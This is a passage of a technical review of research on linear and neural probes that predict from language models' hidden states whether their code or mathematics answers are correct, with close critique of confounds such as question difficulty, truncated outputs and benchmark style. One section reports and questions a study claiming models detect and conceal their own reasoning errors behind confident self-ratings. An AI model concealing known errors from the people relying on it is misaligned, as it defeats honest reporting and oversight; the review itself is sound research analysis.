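where a is a vector that the probe learns together with its classifier. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The probe multiplies each hidden state by its weight, combines the results into one vector and classifies that. Because the weights depend on the hidden states, they can differ from one program to the next.

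In one example, three models wrote nearly the same faulty function, which checked whether a number was the sum of two squares instead of the difference. OPENIA detected the error in only one of the three, and AutoProbe in all of them. AutoProbe's average gain over six models was much smaller. Its accuracy was 67% on HumanEval after training on MBPP, compared with 64% for OPENIA, and 82% on DevEval, compared with 80%. o4-mini averaged 94% on HumanEval but only 76% on DevEval, where it could not see the rest of the project.

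The gain was larger for security, where AutoProbe averaged 87% and OPENIA 79%. The security labels came from two static analysers, which check code for vulnerabilities without running it. A probe can do well on such labels by recognising features of the code's text, and the CodeT5+ classifier, which takes only that text as input, reached 81%.

### Predicting success from the prompt

In *Code Correctness Signals in LLM Hidden States*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether the first program by Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 would pass its tests. The probe used only the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. On 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, it reached an AUC of 0.881, according to the latest version of the paper, now titled *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*.

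Harder problems in LiveCodeBench tend to have longer descriptions, so Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length from each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state. For the number in position d, he fitted a straight line on the training tasks,

h_d ≈ a_d + b_d·n

where n is the number of tokens in the prompt, and then replaced h_d with h_d − (a_d + b_d·n). On the training tasks, the corrected numbers have no linear correlation with length. A linear probe fitted to them scored 0.842, still far above the 0.657 for prompt length alone.

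So prompt length explains little of the probe's success. The correction may even remove some legitimate information, because it removes everything that varies linearly with length. But it does not remove question difficulty, since a problem with a short description can still be hard.

Earlier versions of the paper reported higher figures. One gave 0.955 for the original hidden states, 0.940 after the correction and 0.720 for length alone. In that version, the model could write at most 768 tokens per program, and only about 14% of its first attempts passed. Of the 382 that failed, at least 136 had reached the limit. The latest version allows 1,024 tokens, and 40.1% of first attempts pass. Part of the earlier probe's score probably came from predicting which programs would be cut off, the same problem that affected Kirin's and David's labels for mathematics.

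The versions also differ on a second experiment, in which the model tried to repair its failed programs. Di Cicco looked for a direction in which the hidden state moves when a repair is going to succeed. One version reports such a direction even after correcting for the length of the failed code, the growth of the prompt and the type of error. In another, the direction disappears after the same correction. The latest version leaves the question open.

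In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) also looked at the end of the prompt, where they searched for single features that predict success. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Tahimic and Cheng applied one to Gemma-2-2b on MBPP tasks and picked the feature whose strength differed most clearly between tasks the model failed and tasks it solved.

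This feature carried little information about whether a program was wrong, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Tahimic and Cheng describe it as a reliable predictor of errors, and its F1 score was 0.821. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged programs that are wrong (0.703 for this feature), with recall, the share of wrong programs that get flagged (0.985). But if 70% of the programs were wrong, flagging every program would give a precision of 0.70, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82, so AUROC is a better guide. The best feature for predicting correct programs had a similar AUROC and seemed to respond to formatting. Di Cicco's probe does much better, perhaps because it uses the whole hidden state, although he also used a stronger model and different tasks.

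Tahimic and Cheng then tested whether adding a feature's direction to the hidden states would improve the code. They used a different feature, which was active more often before correct programs. Adding its direction fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. When they changed the model's weights so that it could no longer write to this direction, 83.6% of its correct programs failed, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated direction. The changed model often produced only comments or nothing, so the direction may be needed for writing any code, not only correct code.

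### Finding a direction from pairs of programs

Ribeiro and Devanbu avoid question difficulty by comparing programs written for the same task. Their method, adapted from earlier work on truthfulness, has six steps:

1. Collect pairs of programs, one correct and one incorrect, for the same task. Put each program into a prompt with the task description and record the hidden state at the last token, at every layer.
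2. At each layer, subtract one hidden state in the pair from the other. Both prompts describe the same task, so much of the information about the task cancels out.
3. Centre the differences by subtracting their mean. Then use principal component analysis (PCA) to find v, the direction along which they vary most.
4. PCA does not determine which end of v stands for "correct", so choose the sign that gives most correct programs the higher score.
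5. Try each layer's direction on a separate set of pairs and keep the layer that separates them best.
6. To score a new program, ask the model to consider how correct it is, take the hidden state h at the end of this prompt and compute v·h. The program with the highest score ranks first.

The method needs very little data. The researchers used 15 pairs to find the direction for HumanEval and 46 for BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark whose tasks draw on many software libraries.

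The first test used the direction to pick the correct program out of four, in each of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This worked on 41% to 61% of HumanEval tasks and 50% to 56% of BigCodeBench tasks, more often than picking by the model's token probabilities or stated confidence.

The token probabilities suggest a problem with this test, however. On BigCodeBench, choosing by token probability found the correct program only 5% to 6% of the time, when guessing would find it 25% of the time. The correct program was always the benchmark's own solution, and the three incorrect ones were always failed attempts by other language models. A score this far below chance means the models must have consistently assigned lower probabilities to the benchmark's solutions than to the failed attempts. The two groups probably differ in style as well as correctness, and the programs in each pair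 used to find the direction differ in the same way. The direction may therefore partly reflect the benchmark's style.

### Ranking a model's own programs

A second experiment removes this problem because all the candidates come from the same model. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and Ribeiro and Devanbu used the direction to rank them without running any tests. They also tried directions from MBPP+, an easier benchmark, and from 20 synthetic tasks for which a single Llama model had written both the correct and the incorrect programs. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the top-ranked program passed all tests, averaged over the four models.

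| Method of choosing the program | HumanEval | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 53.7 | 4.6 |
| Token probability | 57.5 | 4.4 |
| Direction from the same benchmark | 56.4 | 3.5 |
| Direction from MBPP+ | 41.1 | 5.2 |
| Direction from synthetic tasks | 59.5 | 5.5 |
| RankEF | 56.6 | 5.4 |

The best direction did at least as well as RankEF, a separate model that learned to rank programs from the results of running thousands of them. Preparing RankEF took 172 hours of computing time, while finding a direction took a few seconds.

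The gains over random choice are small, though, and few of the differences between methods were statistically significant. On BigCodeBench, the direction from the same benchmark did worse than random choice for all four models, even though it had picked the correct program more than half the time in the first test. This would happen if the direction partly tracked the benchmark's style, which doesn't help in choosing among programs by one model. The direction from synthetic tasks, where both programs in a pair had the same author, was the best at ranking the models' own programs, but on BigCodeBench it did no better than chance in the first test.

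The ten HumanEval programs were sampled at a high temperature, which makes a model's choice of tokens more random. A single program sampled at a low temperature passed on 59.9% of tasks on average, about as often as the best-ranked of the ten. Generating one program also takes less computation than generating and ranking ten.

Ranking with a trained probe also helps a little. Bui and colleagues trained OPENIA on each model's own correct and incorrect programs, so both groups came from the same model. Using OPENIA to choose among several candidate programs raised the success rate by about 7% on average. For Code Llama 7B, on new tasks from the same benchmark, the rate rose from 51% to 57%. The probe must therefore detect some differences between programs for the same task, which task difficulty cannot explain.

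### Varying the method and the pairs

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, examined how much the direction depends on how it is found. They used the same four models and the same task of choosing among four programs, but varied the construction method, the prompt wording, the hidden states they read and the source of the pairs, which gave 576 combinations.

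The only alternative that did better on both benchmarks replaced PCA with a difference of means, which is the mean hidden state of the correct programs minus the mean of the incorrect ones. Suppose that half the differences between paired correct and incorrect programs are (1, 3) and the other half are (1, −3). The first number is always positive, so it might reflect correctness, while the second might reflect something irrelevant such as code length. PCA picks the second because it varies most. The difference of means is (1, 0), which keeps only what the pairs share. It would also keep any consistent difference in style between correct and incorrect programs.

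The best place to read the hidden states depended on the benchmark. With the difference of means and a plain prompt, averaging over all the program's tokens gave 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench, compared with 48% to 54% for the last token. On HumanEval, the last token was better, with 65% to 75% compared with 50% to 64% for the average. These results are well above those of the original study, but applying the method to a new kind of task would require labelled programs to find out which version works.

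On BigCodeBench, accuracy depended most on the source of the pairs. It averaged 52% with pairs from BigCodeBench itself, 35% with pairs from MBPP+ and 22% with synthetic pairs. Chance is 25%, but some combinations scored below 10%, so their directions must track some property that goes with correct programs in the synthetic pairs and with incorrect ones in BigCodeBench. On HumanEval, the averages were 50%, 43% and 42%.

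Ribeiro and colleagues expected pairs of programs that differ only in the error to give a cleaner direction. They made such pairs by introducing a small fault into a correct solution, for example by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign or deleting a statement, and kept the altered programs that failed their tests. On BigCodeBench, directions found from these pairs separated new pairs of the same kind with 83.3% accuracy. However, they scored 19.6% on the usual task of choosing among four programs, compared with 56.7% for directions found from the original pairs.

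Part of this drop came from choosing the wrong layer, since the layer that best detects small faults is not the best for comparing independent programs. But even at the best layer, the new directions reached only 36.8%, against 61.6% for the original ones. The researchers also added versions of the faulty programs that another model had rewritten without removing the fault, for example by renaming variables, but this made almost no difference.

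They conclude that spotting a fault in a copy of a correct program is a different task from judging a program written independently. The injected faults may also differ from the mistakes that models make. The style of the benchmark's solutions could also explain the result. Both programs in each new pair derive from the benchmark's solution, so a direction found from these pairs is unlikely to reflect its style, whereas style is a useful clue in the original pairs. Adding correct programs written by language models to the four candidates would help separate these explanations.

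In either case, 83.3% accuracy on one kind of pair does not show that a direction represents correctness in general. On HumanEval, however, directions found from small faults scored 47.6% in the choice among four programs, well above chance and close to the 52.8% for the original pairs. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, they scored 60.7%. The models' hidden states therefore contain some information about errors that carries over from altered copies to independently written programs, at least for short, self-contained functions.

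## Expected success and question difficulty

Most of the experiments so far mix easy and hard questions. A probe can score well on this mix by recognising which questions the model usually gets wrong, without detecting anything about an individual answer. To find out whether a probe does more than this, researchers have to separate the correctness of an answer from the model's chance of success on the question.

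### Expected success

The expected success of a model on a question is the probability that the model answers it correctly. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same model can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, estimate expected success by sampling K answers to a question and taking the fraction that are correct:

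ŝ = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_K) / K

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If a model works out 14 × 14 ten times and gets 196 seven times, ŝ, the fraction of correct answers, is 0.7. All ten answers have the same ŝ, although y is 1 for seven of them and 0 for the other three. ŝ also depends on the model and its settings, so a question that is difficult for one model may be easy for another.

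Even someone who knew the expected success exactly could not always predict whether an answer would be correct. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) took 148 partial solutions from which a small model had reached the right answer in one to three of four attempts, and had the model continue each one four more times. Of the 148, 55 led to the right answer in three to five of the eight total attempts.

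Expected success can change as a solution develops, and researchers can try to track it with a probe. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) had models pause partway through a mathematics problem and write a question about their own reasoning. A probe then used the hidden states from before and after this question to predict how often the model would answer the problem correctly. When the prediction was low, the model received an answer to its question and rewrote its last step. This intervention harmed correct solutions about as often as it corrected wrong ones.

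### How difficulty alone produces a high AUROC

Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and is right nine times, and answers a hard question ten times and is right once. A probe that reads only difficulty gives every answer to the easy question a score of 0.9 and every answer to the hard question a score of 0.1. With ten correct and ten incorrect answers, there are 100 correct-incorrect pairs:

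- In 81 pairs, the correct answer is to the easy question and the incorrect one is to the hard question. The probe ranks all of these pairs correctly.
- In 18 pairs, both answers are to the same question. Their scores are equal, so each pair counts as half.
- In one pair, the correct answer is to the hard question and the incorrect one is to the easy question. The probe ranks this pair wrongly.

The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. The probe is also perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are correct. Yet its AUROC within each question is 0.5, so it cannot help find the one wrong answer among the ten to the easy question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar example.

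Bulut writes the general relationship as

AUROC = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between

where λ is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which both answers are to the same question. In the example, λ is 0.18. It is usually much smaller. With 100 questions and five correct and five incorrect answers to each, it is 0.01, so the overall AUROC hardly depends on whether the probe can tell answers to the same question apart. Many studies, including David's, collect only one answer per question. In that case λ is zero, and difficulty could explain even a very high AUROC.

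Bulut shows that this happens with real data. On 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a measure of difficulty that used nothing from the solution it was scoring reached an AUROC of 0.873, as high as many published correctness probes. Bulut also closely reconstructed an earlier experiment in which a probe, like David's, reads the first four tokens of a solution. Its AUROC was 0.849 overall but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. A probe trained to separate correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem detected only a small signal, most of it from three problems.

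In another test, on mathematics problems, predictions based on features of the question scored 0.83, and adding fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens of reasoning raised the score to 0.85. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.05 to 0.17. The test had only 17 problems, each attempted by two small models, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in token certainty, which measures how strongly a model favours its most likely next tokens over others. In all five models they tested, certainty separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Information about difficulty appeared early in the response, while the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end. If hidden states follow the same pattern, David's probe would mostly have detected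 difficulty, and the probe used by Sun, Dong and colleagues would mostly have relied on the answer itself. This would help explain why David's probe worked after four tokens, while Sun, Dong and colleagues could predict correctness well only in the last steps.

### Probes that read only the question

A probe applied at the end of the prompt can predict only expected success. The hidden state there is the same for every attempt at the question, so the probe gives all attempts the same score. This also applies to Di Cicco's probe for code.

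Such a probe can still be informative about the model. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) distinguishes information in this hidden state about the question, such as its topic, from information about what the model itself knows. The first kind is available to any reader of the question.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on trivia questions and applied it unchanged to other subjects. They computed the probe's direction as a difference of means. For comparison, they trained a classifier on numerical summaries of the questions' text, produced by a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the range of AUROCs across six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

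| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (the training subject) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text classifier did slightly better than the probe on trivia for most models but transferred much worse, which suggests that the probe uses information about the model's own knowledge. Some models answered "I don't know" to certain questions, which the probe scored especially low. For one model, the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein were among the correct answers with the highest scores. The direction may therefore reflect how familiar the model is with the subject.

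Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude from the GSM8K results that factual recall and mathematical reasoning may have separate correctness signals. But the same probe did well on sums such as 5 plus 2, so the difference is not simply between factual questions and arithmetic. The models solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems, which suggests they answered without writing out their reasoning. Familiarity with a subject is a poor predictor of whether a model can do several steps of arithmetic at once.

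Probes do better on mathematics when they are trained on it. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the difficulty of competition problems, measured both by the results of students who had taken the competition and by the model's own success rate. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty, which is 1 if the two orders agree perfectly, was 0.83 to 0.87 for difficulty for students but only 0.40 to 0.64 for difficulty for the model. The probes trained on the model's success rate still predicted its failures better than the students' results did.

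Expected success was harder to predict when the model reasoned for longer. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, has three reasoning settings. Its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% at the lowest setting to 92.0% at the highest, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The AUROC of a classifier based on the words in the question also fell, from 0.68 to 0.58, so part of the decline probably comes from the task rather than the hidden states. As a model solves more problems, its remaining failures may depend less on anything visible in the question.

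A neural-network probe still reached an AUROC of 0.76 at the highest setting, which Lugoloobi and colleagues take as evidence that the information is present in a non-linear form. This evidence is weak because the AUROC is an average over three datasets, one of which is the 2025 AIME competition, with only 30 problems. The model solved 93.3% of them at this setting, so one third of the average depends on just two failures. On the larger set of competition problems, the neural-network probe's correlation with the model's success rate fell to 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe.

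Some applications need only an estimate of expected success. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose which of several models should answer each question, weighing predicted success against cost. On MATH, this method matched the accuracy of the best model at about 70% lower cost.

Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe can predict if a chain of thought will succeed before the model generates its first token. Their paper, *Knowing Before Saying*, covers two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on three sets of mathematics problems, each with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. A neural-network probe was 60% to 76% accurate. BERT, a language model trained to make the same prediction from the text alone, was 54% to 69% accurate. The probe's lead ranged from 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points.

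For the 8-billion-parameter model, reading the whole solution raised the probe's accuracy from 60% to 69% on algebra questions but left it at 76% on olympiad problems. The olympiad probe may therefore have relied mainly on question difficulty throughout. Afzal and colleagues collected only one solution per problem and always chose the model's most likely next token, so their data are not enough to test this.

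The wording of a question also affects expected success. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 2,000 arithmetic problems in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for problems in digits, such as "44 + 22", but 36.4% for the same problems in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

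The researchers identified the 1% of units inside each model that contributed most to its answers on problems written in digits. They then measured how much these units contributed to the model's answer on each problem written in words. When the contribution was low, the answer was almost always wrong. A high contribution made a correct answer more likely but did not guarantee it.

On Llama-3.1-8B, this measure explained at least as much of the variation in correctness as two trained probes, and it needed no labels. However, the probes were trained only on problems written in digits and tested on problems written in words. The model's uncertainty about its next token was about as informative in English and clearly more informative in Spanish and Italian.

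### Three errors in measuring prediction

Predicting whether one particular attempt is correct requires information from after the model has started to write. Kirin looked for such information in Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times on every token. Most experiments use generated logic questions, which give some facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The model answered each question four times.

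In the original test, the probe read everything before the line marked as the final answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.763, compared with 0.652 for features such as text length and token probabilities. Kirin later audited this test and a similar one on GSM8K and found three errors.

**The text may already state the answer.** More than half of the logic answers contained a correct conclusion for the probe to check, and about 90% of the questions had at least one such answer. Cutting the text at the final-answer line could also remove the reasoning, because the model sometimes wrote an empty answer line first.

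**The cut-off may depend on the label.** On GSM8K, Kirin cut each solution where the reference answer first appeared, or at the final-answer line if that came first, to keep the correct number out of the text. A correct solution must contain the reference answer and may mention it well before the end, whereas an incorrect solution often never mentions it and is kept up to the final-answer line. The length of the remaining text therefore partly reveals the label. Length features alone reached 0.687 in this test, although long solutions may also be wrong more often for other reasons.

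**A token limit can cause unfinished answers to be labeled wrong.** This error explains why Kirin's GSM8K accuracy jumped when the limit rose from 224 to 448 tokens. In a check on 600 other problems, the original procedure had marked 747 of 2,400 answers as wrong when they were right. Hard questions tend to need longer solutions, so these mistaken labels make difficulty look more closely related to correctness than it is. Afzal and colleagues stopped their models after 512 tokens, and one model's solutions to olympiad problems averaged about 400 tokens, so the limit probably affected some of their labels too.

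### The first 48 tokens

Kirin then designed a test to avoid these errors. The probe reads the hidden states for the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the answer. This cut-off is the same for every answer. Kirin chose it, without using the labels, so that at least 75% of the training answers would not yet have stated a conclusion. A detector removed the answers that had already stated one.

On 412 held-out answers, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758. Token confidence, based on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, reached only 0.515. But two simple features of the question, prompt length and the number of reasoning steps required, together reached 0.686.

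To better test the role of question difficulty, Kirin generated 1,164 new questions and fixed the analysis in advance. The baseline now combined token confidence with six facts about each question, including its length, the number of rules and the correct option. The baseline scored 0.681 and the hidden states 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Whether this interval included zero depended on how the software happened to divide the questions into groups.

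This baseline is demanding because it uses the correct option, which nobody would know for a new question. Kirin included the option because the hidden states contain information about it. On the first set of questions, Kirin trained a probe to predict which option an answer would end with and applied it to 155 wrong answers. The probe picked the correct option 70% of the time and the model's actual answer 17% of the time. Similarly, in the addition experiments, hidden states contained the right digit even when Gemma was about to write a wrong one. But when two answers to the same question ended in different options, the probe could not tell which answer ended in which option. It had learned something about the question's solution, but nothing measurable about which option a particular attempt would end with.

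Comparing answers to the same question gives the clearest evidence of a signal beyond difficulty. The held-out part of the 1,164 questions contained 73 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, from 43 questions. The correctness probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of these pairs (interval 64% to 83%), while the baseline did so in 52%, close to chance. Over all 237 pairs in this set, the probe was right in 71%, and in the earlier set it was right in 68% of 209 pairs.

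A later check showed that in 78% of the 237 pairs, the model stated the incorrect answer sooner than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly but only 52% of the others. The probe may therefore be detecting signs in the first 48 tokens that the model is about to answer early, and early answers to these questions are often wrong.

The text also contained this information. Kirin trained DeBERTa, a language model for classifying text, to predict correctness from the prompt and the same 48 tokens. On the first set of questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.770, compared with the probe's 0.758. On the 1,164 questions, it ranked 72% of the 73 pairs correctly. Over all 237 pairs, DeBERTa and the probe each ranked 74% correctly when Kirin scored them the same way. Even a simple classifier based on words and word fragments ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly.

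The match is less certain on the first set. The model sometimes gave an answer, kept writing, and then gave another. When Kirin labelled each response by its first answer instead of its last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe reached 0.777.

Kirin could not establish the within-question result on GSM8K or on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a closely related model. The probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% of 102 pairs on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, and both intervals include chance. The positive results therefore come from one model and one kind of logic question, and the study tested correctness probes only on a single family of small models.

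Kirin also trained a probe to rank finished answers to the same question, using candidates from public datasets. The probe scores a pair as w·(h_A − h_B), where the subtraction cancels out information about the question, as in Ribeiro and Devanbu's method. At layer 8, it ranked one of the best candidates first in 40% of cases after the model's first pass through its layers, 56% after the second and 63% after the third, compared with 28% by chance. The same direction worked on every pass, which suggests that repeated processing strengthens the signal without changing its form. However, many of the wrong candidates were altered copies of correct answers, and the probes did no better than chance on the model's own answers to 16 questions.

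The signal had limited practical value. When Kirin kept the 70% of logic answers that a probe scored highest just before the final-answer line, 92.6% of them were correct, compared with 88.4% when it ranked answers by length and token probabilities. In choosing one of four finished answers, a probe did better than chance but no better than a rule based on length and formatting. The 48-token probe added nothing measurable once the model had finished all four answers, because agreement among the answers already predicted correctness well.

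### Controls for a claim about correctness

To show that a probe detects the correctness of individual answers, researchers need to sample several answers to each question, with some randomness. They can then compute the AUROC separately for every question that has both correct and incorrect answers, and average the results. The uncertainty of this average depends mainly on the number of questions, since answers to the same question are not independent. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) also subtracts the average hidden state for each problem from all attempts at that problem before fitting a probe, so that differences in difficulty cannot determine the probe's direction.

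A within-question comparison needs both correct and incorrect answers to the same question, so it leaves out questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. This excludes mistakes that the model repeats on every attempt, which may be the kind that people most need help to catch. To include these questions, researchers can compare answers to different questions of similar difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) groups questions by how many of three other models solved them and compares answers only within each group. This is a weaker control, because it has only four levels of difficulty and a question that the other models solve may still be hard for the one under study.

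Studies with only one answer per question should at least compare the probe with a baseline that uses only the question. A baseline built from the question's length and topic is weak, and a probe at the end of the prompt is stronger because it includes whatever the model has already encoded about its chances of answering correctly. When Kirin added the hidden state from the end of the prompt to the baseline, the first 48 tokens of the answer still raised the AUROC by 0.049 (interval 0.008 to 0.089).

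The other controls depend on what researchers claim. To show that a probe predicts an answer, they must cut off its input before the model states any answer, at a point that does not depend on the label. They must also give the model enough tokens to finish or count unfinished answers separately. To show that hidden states reveal more than the text, they must compare the probe with a well-trained text classifier that reads the same tokens. Even a probe that passes these tests may be detecting something that only correlates with correctness, such as the timing of the answer in Kirin's data or the model's confidence in its answer.

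## Stated confidence and the gap between hidden states and output

People who use a chat model cannot read its hidden states, but they can ask it how sure it is. The rating or percentage it gives is its stated confidence. Probes often separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, and several papers conclude that hidden states contain information about errors that the output does not show.

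How much a probe shows about the gap between a model's hidden states and its output depends on what researchers compare it with. Stated confidence is the easiest comparison to beat. Scores computed from the model's token probabilities, or from the agreement among several sampled answers, are harder to beat because they don't rely on the model's description of itself. To show that information about correctness is missing from the text altogether, a probe has to beat a capable reader who checks the solution, since such a reader may find an error even when the model claims to be confident.

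### Token probabilities and agreement among answers

A common score is the average log-probability of a response,

(1/n) Σ ln pₜ

where pₜ is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote at position t, and n is the number of tokens. In a long solution, this average can bury a doubtful step. Suppose 99 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one digit has a probability of 0.3. The average corresponds to 0.98 per token, while the lowest probability is 0.3.

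*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compared probes with token-level confidence scores. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on mathematics questions, averaging the scores over the whole response gave an AUROC of 0.75, and taking the lowest score among the answer tokens gave 0.89. A probe on the hidden state at the last answer token reached 0.95, which is 0.20 higher than the first baseline but only 0.06 higher than the second. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) also examines which tokens to include and how to combine their scores for mathematics.

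Even the best of these scores uses only the probability of the token the model wrote, although the model also scores every other possible token. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, studied how much information those other token scores contain. They showed images to three models and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the image contained a blue sphere. A linear classifier could also identify the sphere's size and material from the highest-scoring candidates for the first word of the reply. The experiment did not involve correctness, but it suggests that a single averaged probability leaves out much of the information in the output scores.

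Researchers can measure agreement among sampled answers without using probabilities, by having the model answer the same question several times and counting how often the answers match. This method detects inconsistent answers well, but it misses a mistake that the model repeats every time.

### The claim that models conceal their errors

Yuan and colleagues made all three kinds of comparison in May 2026 and concluded that models detect their own reasoning errors and conceal them. The table shows how well each method predicted whether Qwen2.5-3B had solved 200 competition problems.

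| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the complete solution | 0.953 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.823 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.721 |
| Unsupervised probe (the method of Burns and colleagues) | 0.718 |
| Log-probability of the solution | 0.676 |
| Stated confidence from 1 to 5 | 0.674 |

The model's average confidence was 4.87 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones, a small difference that still gives some information about correctness. If the model answered only 4 or 5, it would have given a 5 to 87% of its correct solutions and 55% of its wrong ones, for an AUROC of 0.66.

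Yuan and colleagues call a solution "unfaithful" if the model rates its confidence at 4 or more and the probe gives it an error probability above 0.5. Of the wrong solutions, 65% met both conditions. But the model gave high ratings to nearly every solution, so this figure mostly reflects how many wrong solutions the probe flagged.

One paper tested whether errors show in the text of the first reasoning step. A probe on the hidden state at that step scored 0.787, while a classifier based on weighted word counts scored 0.590. The paper calls the difference of 0.197 the "concealment gap".

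The 0.95 in the paper's summary comes from one small model. The four other models tested on new problems scored between 0.72 and 0.85. The remaining four, including the 72-billion-parameter model with the highest score, have only cross-validated scores on the 100 training problems, and the researchers also used those scores to choose which layer to probe. Such scores can be much too high. For example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.918 in cross-validation but 0.724 on new problems. The comparison with other methods covers only the 3-billion-parameter model.

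Unfinished solutions may have inflated some of the probe scores. Yuan and colleagues limited the chain of thought to 512 tokens and do not report how many solutions reached the limit. The 72B model solved only 33% of the problems, compared with 53% for the 3B model, possibly because many of its solutions were cut off. A complete solution ends with a line stating the answer, so a probe on the last token could easily distinguish it from one cut off at an arbitrary point. The 3B probe also needed only ten problems to reach a cross-validated score of 0.917, as one would expect if it relied on a simple cue.

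Question difficulty explains another part of the result. Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, using up to 24 problems per model. In the 3B model, the probe's average error score was 0.278 for right solutions and 0.481 for wrong ones, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. The difference was slightly larger for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.13 standard deviations for the 14B model. In the one reasoning model they tested, wrong solutions had lower error scores than right ones, though this comparison used only 14 problems. The probes therefore seem to detect something about individual solutions, but far less than 0.95 suggests.

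The first-step comparison has similar weaknesses. The probe's score comes from 89 problems, and even the complete solution gave only 0.800 on these. The hidden state at the first step also contains information about the question, while the classifier had only the text of the step. A classifier that counts words also can't check a calculation. A better text model might have done about as well as the probe, as the language model that Kirin trained on the text of logic answers did.

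In one of the paper's examples, the model has to work out how much milk 52 cows give in a week if each gives 5 litres a day. It correctly finds 260 litres a day, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7. The model rates its confidence at 5 out of 5, while the probe gives an error probability of 0.932. Yuan and colleagues present this as an error without any outward sign, but a reader who knows that a week has 7 days can see it, so whether an error is visible depends on who reads the solution.

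The experiments support the claim that a probe on the 3B model's hidden states predicts its errors better than the model's own rating does. "Concealment" also suggests that the model could have reported the error and did not. A probe learns from labelled answers how to extract information about errors, but the part of the model that produces the rating may be unable to use that information. Other researchers have tested directly whether it can.

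### Right answers that the model does not choose

The idea that a model may have the right answer and still give a wrong one predates these experiments. Orgad and colleagues had Mistral-7B-Instruct answer each question 30 times and used their probe to pick one of the answers. On trivia, mathematics and questions about what a pronoun refers to, this was more accurate than taking the model's most likely answer, a random answer or the most frequent one.

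For some groups of questions, the gain was 30 to 40 percentage points. In one of these groups, the model gave the same wrong answer to each question at least half the time but the right answer at least once. The most frequent answer to these questions is wrong almost by definition, so any method with some ability to recognise right answers will do much better. The probe hardly helped on questions that the model usually got right.

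Orgad and colleagues found that a probe gives a higher score to the right answer once the model has written it, which is a form of recognition. They conclude that a model may encode the correct answer and yet consistently generate an incorrect one, but their experiment doesn't show that the right answer is present in the hidden states while the model is writing a wrong one. The experiments on three-digit addition are better evidence for that, because a probe recovered the correct digit just before the model wrote a different one.

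Repeated errors were also the hardest to identify. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognise different patterns in the 30 answers. The probes easily recognised questions with more than ten different answers, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions to which the model kept giving the same wrong answer, where agreement among answers fails as a sign of correctness, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67.

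Yuan and colleagues had much less success when they used their probe to choose among complete solutions. With 12 solutions per problem, the probe's choice was right 62% of the time for the 3B model, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most frequent answer. At least one of the 12 solutions was correct for 88% of the problems. For the 7B model, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice.

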